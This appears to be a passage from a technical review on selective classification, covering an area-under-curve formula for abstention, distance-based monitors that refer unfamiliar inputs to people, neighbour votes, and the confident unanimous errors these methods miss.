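To compare whole systems, researchers often use the area under the curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the usual area gives too much weight to a few errors with very high confidence. It proposes averaging the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, over every level of coverage. With a for accuracy and A for the AUROC with which the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, this average is

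(1 − A) a (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

A lower result is better. The formula shows how much better a new head must be at abstaining to make up for lost accuracy. In the visual memory study, the linear probe was 86.3% accurate and the best vote was 83.6%. If the probe's confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 (an invented value), its result would be 0.027, and the vote would need an AUROC of 0.90 to match it. The calculation is easy to repeat with measured values.

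A curve based only on ordinary test data is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. The test set should include some of these inputs, and any answer to an input that fits none of the available labels should count as an error.

### Running a distance monitor beside the original head

Sun et al., Park et al. and Yang et al. all kept the original head, so their results support adding a distance monitor rather than replacing the head. With such a monitor, the operator stores vectors from the frozen encoder, sets a distance threshold using held-out examples and passes inputs beyond it to a person. The original head still handles the remaining inputs, so accuracy on them doesn't suffer from a weaker replacement. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of any such detector.

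The operator can also monitor for disagreement by running a neighbour vote in the background and referring an input to a person if the neighbours are split or their majority label differs from the original head's answer. This requires labels and a neighbour search, but the original head still makes the decision.

The operator should first check whether the model's outputs already contain most of the useful information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined several signals from language models' outputs into a strong error detector. Adding the models' internal vectors raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. They did not test neighbour distance specifically, but the result is a reason to compare any monitor with other output signals as well as plain softmax.

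After a head swap, the same library controls both the answer and the decision to abstain. Suppose a bank keeps its original head and adds a monitor, which flags a new type of fraud as unfamiliar. Staff then add 50 examples of the fraud to the library. Later cases now lie close to stored examples, so the monitor stops flagging them, but the original head has no label for the new fraud and will assign them to an old category. The update has made the system worse, because these errors now go unflagged. With a neighbour vote, the same 50 examples would stop the flags and also supply the new label. A bank that uses only a monitor should keep new categories out of its library until someone has retrained the head.

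If an operator deletes all the stored cases of one kind, a neighbour head with a distance threshold may start to abstain on inputs of that kind. The original head without a monitor would answer them as before.

### Confident, unanimous errors

All of these rules depend on the encoder. If the encoder gives a misclassified input nearly the same vector as correctly classified ones, the input's neighbours will be close and unanimous, and its credibility will be high. About half of the errors in the forest-trail study came from unanimous votes.

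In an extreme case, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their vectors overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A neighbour vote would probably label many of the dogs as cats, with close neighbours that all agree. Combining distance with the original head's confidence would not solve this, because the head uses the same vectors.

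Larger encoders reduce the problem slowly. A linear classifier was trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real operator would not have in advance. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, its AUROC on a difficult set of new categories was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1.0.

Storing examples of "none of these" helps only with inputs similar to those examples. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

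A second encoder with different training may not confuse the same inputs, so disagreement between the two encoders' votes could expose some of these errors. The operator can also have people review a random sample of decisions for which the nearest examples were close and unanimous. If 6% of these decisions are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about 12 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. Most of the errors outside the sample would go unnoticed.
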